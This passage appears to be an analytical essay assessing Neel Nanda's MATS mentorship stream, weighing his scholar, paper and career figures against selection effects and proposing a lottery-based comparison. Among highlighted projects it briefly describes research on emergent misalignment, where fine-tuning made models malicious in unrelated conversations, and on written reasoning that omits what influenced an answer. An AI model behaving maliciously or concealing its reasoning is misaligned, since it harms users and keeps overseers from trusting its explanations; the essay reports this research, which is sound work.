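Nanda thinks so little time can matter because research taste is slow to learn but quick to use. Scholars can do the daily coding and run the experiments themselves. Taste comes slowly because someone who picks a bad problem may not find out for months, and even then may not know whether to blame the problem or the execution. But an experienced researcher can look at a graph and point out within a minute that a less interesting explanation would produce the same curve.

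Nanda uses his own research taste to guide scholars while they develop theirs. He helps them choose a problem, decide when to abandon it, design experiments that could prove them wrong, and find papers they have missed. Some scholars value having a light-touch manager who keeps them accountable. Past scholars have told him that he is good at finding flaws in their work, generating ideas and keeping them motivated, but that he expects independence and can be blunt.

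Scholars also get help from others. MATS's research managers meet most scholars every week, and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who works with Nanda at Google DeepMind, co-supervised some Winter 2026 work with him. Scholars get a stipend, computing power and an office full of people working on similar problems. Even if the programme as a whole causes their success, it is hard to say how much of that success comes from those 18 hours.

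### The totals

Nanda gave his fullest account of results in August 2025, in the call for Winter 2026 applications. "Frontier labs" are the companies that build the most advanced AI models.

| Nanda's figures, August 2025 | Number | Share of the 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Junior researchers mentored in three years | 50 | – |
| MATS papers supervised | more than 30 | – |
| Papers at top conferences | 15 | – |
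| Alumni doing interpretability at frontier labs | 7 | 14% |
| Alumni leading teams at the UK AI Security Institute | 2 | 4% |

The 50 probably includes only scholars, not the trainees Nanda turned down, since two early cohorts alone had 52 trainees. This fits the known cohort sizes. Nine scholars in Summer 2023 and 33 in the next four cohorts make 42, which leaves eight for Winter 2022-23. The host of the 80,000 Hours podcast also mentioned about 50 people and seven alumni, but over four years, when he introduced Nanda in a 2025 interview. The host may well have got these numbers from Nanda, so they are not independent confirmation.

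Nanda's page on the MATS site now gives two totals, about 60 scholars in one paragraph and "about 50 alumni" in another. Adding the eight scholars planned for Winter 2026 to the original 50 gives 58, so the lower figure may be out of date, or it may leave out people who were still in the programme. With Summer 2026 the total should be about 66. Nanda does not appear to have published newer totals for papers or jobs. He still seems to be recruiting, as the effective altruism *Opportunities Board* lists his stream with a deadline of 11 September 2026, five days after MATS's general deadline. The listing is labelled "Winter 2026", but the date fits the Winter 2027 cohort.

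Nanda's claim about how many of his scholars publish varies within the August 2025 call. In the summary, he writes that the "typical" scholar publishes at least one co-first-author paper at a top machine learning conference. Further down he writes "all recent scholars", and in a footnote "almost all", adding that many of the 30 papers were too new to have finished peer review.

The footnote is the most believable version, but even it is barely consistent with his paper count. The eight Summer 2025 scholars were still in the programme, so they can hardly have published yet. The three cohorts before them had 25 scholars. If each paper had two co-first authors, those 25 would need 13 of his 15 top conference papers, leaving two for the roughly 17 scholars in his first two cohorts. Either the early scholars rarely published at top conferences, or a fair number of the later ones had not done so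 yet, or "recent" covers fewer than three cohorts.

The career figure of seven out of 50 leaves out anyone who does interpretability at a university or a nonprofit, and anyone who does another kind of safety work at a lab. The 50 include eight people who had not finished the programme; without them the share is 17 per cent. One of the seven is Arthur Conmy, who leads a team at Google DeepMind under Nanda, his MATS mentor. One of the two at the AI Security Institute is presumably Joseph Bloom, a Winter 2023-24 scholar who, according to MATS, is the institute's Head of Model Transparency.

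### Newcomers and experienced researchers

The 33 scholars in Nanda's four most recent cohorts, as of August 2025, were:

- 9 machine learning PhD students or recent graduates
- 7 undergraduates
- 5 former software engineers
- 3 independent researchers
- 3 machine learning master's students
- 2 quantitative traders
- 1 each of a physics PhD student, a machine learning postdoc, a neuroscience postdoc and a former entrepreneur

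About a fifth were undergraduates, and 13 of the 33 came from postgraduate study or research in machine learning. The list does not include anyone's results, so it cannot show whether the undergraduates did as well as the PhD students.

As evidence, Nanda cites the five newcomers among his eight Summer 2025 scholars, who he reports were "doing fantastically". Halfway through, some of them had helped explain a surprising failure of AI training and others had found new ways to study reasoning models. These examples come from at most five people, and he does not compare the newcomers with the other three scholars.

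A "newcomer" may have research experience in another field. Paul Bogdan, a Summer 2025 scholar, was a postdoc in psychology and neuroscience. The paper he calls perhaps his most notable examined 20 years of psychology research to see which kinds of findings replicate. If he is one of the five, he was new to interpretability but had plenty of practice judging experiments.

Still, newcomers are Nanda's best evidence that scholars learn something. A person who knew little about the field in February and is writing a good paper in it by August has clearly learned a lot. It is unknown whether six months of hard work elsewhere would have taught them as much.

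At the other extreme, Conmy had already co-written a well-known paper tracing how a small language model works out which name should complete a sentence, and Josh Engels had led a paper showing that some models represent the days of the week as a circle. Nanda reports that both say he still added "a fair amount of value". They may be right, but their later success is weak evidence that the training helped, because they were likely to do well anyway. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which both co-wrote with Nanda and others in December 2025, explains his team's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

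### The work he highlights

Nanda's call also names particular projects, and others in the field have built on several of them.

One is the 2024 paper on transcoders by Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Nanda. Much of a language model's processing happens in layers whose individual neurons respond to many unrelated things. A transcoder is a much wider substitute for such a layer, trained to turn the same input into the same output with only a few units active at a time, so that each unit is easier to interpret. Dunefsky and his coauthors found transcoders at least as good as sparse autoencoders, and used them to trace how units in one layer affect units in later ones. In widely read work published nine months later, Anthropic traced computations inside one of its Claude models using a version of the transcoder that writes to several layers at once.

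Javier Ferrando, Oscar Balcells Obeso and colleagues studied why models invent facts. They used sparse autoencoders to find internal signals for whether a model recognises a name, such as that of a film or a basketball player. Strengthening the "known" signal made the model invent facts about names it didn't know, and strengthening the "unknown" signal made it decline to answer about names it did know. *Nanda, Neel*, ML Anthology's index of his papers, lists the study as published in 2025 at ICLR, a top conference. Anthropic later found a similar mechanism in Claude, where signs of a familiar name switch off a default tendency to decline.

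Sparse autoencoders have done less well. ML Anthology also lists a paper by Subhash Kantamneni, Engels, Nanda and others that tested them as a way to detect properties of a text from a model's internal activity. The paper found that they did not consistently beat simpler methods. It is to Nanda's credit that his own group published this result.

The Summer 2025 scholars helped to explain a failure called emergent misalignment. Researchers elsewhere had found that training a model to write insecure code could make it malicious in unrelated conversations. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues got the same effect by training on bad medical advice and other harmful advice, even with very small models. They also found a direction in one model's internal activity, and removing it from differently trained models made those models less malicious. OpenAI published a similar finding at about the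 same time, an internal feature resembling a toxic persona. That makes the result more credible, but it also suggests that the field would have learned much of this without the MATS project.

Bogdan and Uzay Macar, with Nanda and Conmy, asked which sentences in a model's chain of thought affect its answer. They had the model rewrite its reasoning many times from different points and measured how the answers changed. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had an unusually large effect on the answer. Bogdan and colleagues later studied why written reasoning can leave out information that influenced the answer.

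Nanda had recommended the topic of this last project, thinking models, months earlier in *MATS Applications + Research Directions I'm Currently Excited About*. The scholars did the work, but part of their success may come from his sense of which problems were ready to be studied.

Another paper he highlights, on how models refuse harmful requests, prompted follow-up research at several labs, including work at Meta on making refusals more robust.

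Other labs' use of this work is better evidence of its quality than Nanda's praise. But he chose the examples, and half a dozen good projects out of more than 30 papers are weak evidence of how the typical scholar does.

### Selection or training?

Nanda chooses scholars because their sprint projects are among the best. They would therefore probably do better than the other trainees even if he never met them again. The gap between the two groups has two parts:

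gap = effect of the programme on the scholars + head start

The stream's effect is the difference between how the scholars do and how they would have done without a place in it. Their head start is the difference between how they would have done without a place and how the rejected trainees do.

Suppose that seven of eight scholars publish a good paper, and nine of the 24 other trainees do. The gap is 50 percentage points (87.5 minus 37.5). If six of the eight scholars would have published one without the programme, the programme accounts for 12.5 points of the gap and their head start for the other 37.5. If only three would have, the programme accounts for all 50. The published papers would be the same in both cases, so we can't tell from a list of them which is true.

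Data from MATS as a whole suggest that the head start matters. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* used a model to predict from scholars' applications who would later publish. In each of four cohorts, when a random scholar who published was compared with a random one who did not, the model gave the first a higher score 72 to 78 per cent of the time. In the two newest cohorts, scholars' earlier publication record was the strongest single predictor. The percentages are probably too high, because MATS tested the model on the same small groups used to fit it.

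In the same analysis, 62 per cent of the people who left after the main Summer 2024 programme had a publication (26 of 42), compared with 94 per cent of those who stayed for the extension (31 of 33). The extra months of support may have helped, but the people who stayed were also the ones who wanted to continue and whom MATS was willing to fund.

*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, a 2024 survey of alumni, gives a little evidence of how much the programme helped them. 8 per cent said that MATS had contributed nothing to their progress in job applications, while 49 per cent said it had improved their research or technical skills. Only 8 per cent thought it had made their publication "much higher" in quality.

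*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* covers every stream, not just Nanda's. People also find it hard to judge what they would have achieved without MATS. MATS warns that its 2025 alumni survey over-represents successful people because they are more likely to reply. The earlier survey probably has the same problem.

Nanda picks the scholars, supervises them, co-writes their papers and then reports how they did, in a post meant to attract applicants. This could skew even an honest report, because people remember their successes more easily. More detailed ratings from him would not help much, because mentors tend to score a general impression. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* attributes 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in ratings to that impression. Conference acceptances and jobs at other organisations are better measures because other people decide them.

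### Comparison with the rest of MATS

The published figures make it hard to check whether Nanda's scholars did much better than other MATS scholars, which would at least show that his stream is unusual. The table combines each cohort with its extension and uses MATS's count of people with at least one publication by May 2026.

| Cohort | People | With a publication |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023-24 | 51 | 33 (65%) |
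| Summer 2024 | 75 | 57 (76%) |
| Winter 2024-25 | 73 | 56 (77%) |
| Summer 2025 | 96 | 57 (59%) |
| Winter 2026 | 87 | 12 (14%) |

The newest cohorts have had little time to publish. In the first three cohorts, 73 per cent of people had published something, while Nanda reports that "almost all" of his scholars have a paper at a top conference. His scholars appear to have done better on a harder measure, but the MATS figures include them, as well as people in governance and other areas where conference papers are less common. Nanda's scholars also write in pairs, so one accepted paper counts as a success for two people.

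*MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* uses a looser definition of publication, which includes forum posts and codebases. Of 36 scholars, 75 per cent had published, and 57 per cent of those had a conference acceptance. If both percentages count people, about 43 per cent of the scholars had a conference paper. The figures date from about five months after the programme, when many papers would still have been in review.

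Rocket and colleagues report that in Winter 2023-24, mentors thought 77 per cent of the 56 scholars they assessed could achieve a first-author paper at a top conference. More than two years later, 65 per cent of that cohort had a publication of any kind. The forecast looks optimistic, though some scholars may have been able to write such a paper and chosen to do something else.

The career figures are even less comparable. MATS reports that 75 per cent of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security, and *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* gives 80 per cent for those who finished before 2025. Nanda's 14 per cent covers one kind of research at a handful of companies. A former scholar who studies interpretability at a university would count towards the first two figures but not his. The figures therefore don't show whether his alumni do better or worse than MATS alumni overall.

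### A fairer comparison

Nanda could learn more by comparing the pairs of trainees he only just accepts with the pairs he only just rejects. They should be about equally good, so a large difference in their later careers would probably come from the research phase. He would need to write down his ranking before announcing decisions, and somebody else should check, say two years later, who has published and who works in the field.

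One pair on each side gives four people per cohort, so after ten cohorts each group would have 20 people, enough to detect only a large effect. If 80 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other had published, the margin of error on that 30-point difference would be about 28 points, and more after accounting for partners sharing a paper.

The rejected trainees also get help from Nanda and other mentors, so the comparison would measure what a place adds to that help and would understate the value of being supervised at all. It also would not measure the effect of the exploration phase, which both groups attend. To measure that effect, Nanda would have to follow up the applicants who came just below the top 32.

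A lottery would give a cleaner comparison. If Nanda can't choose between four pairs competing for the last two places, he could draw two at random, so that luck alone would decide which pairs got supervision. He would lose little, since by his own account he would have no good reason to prefer one pair to another.
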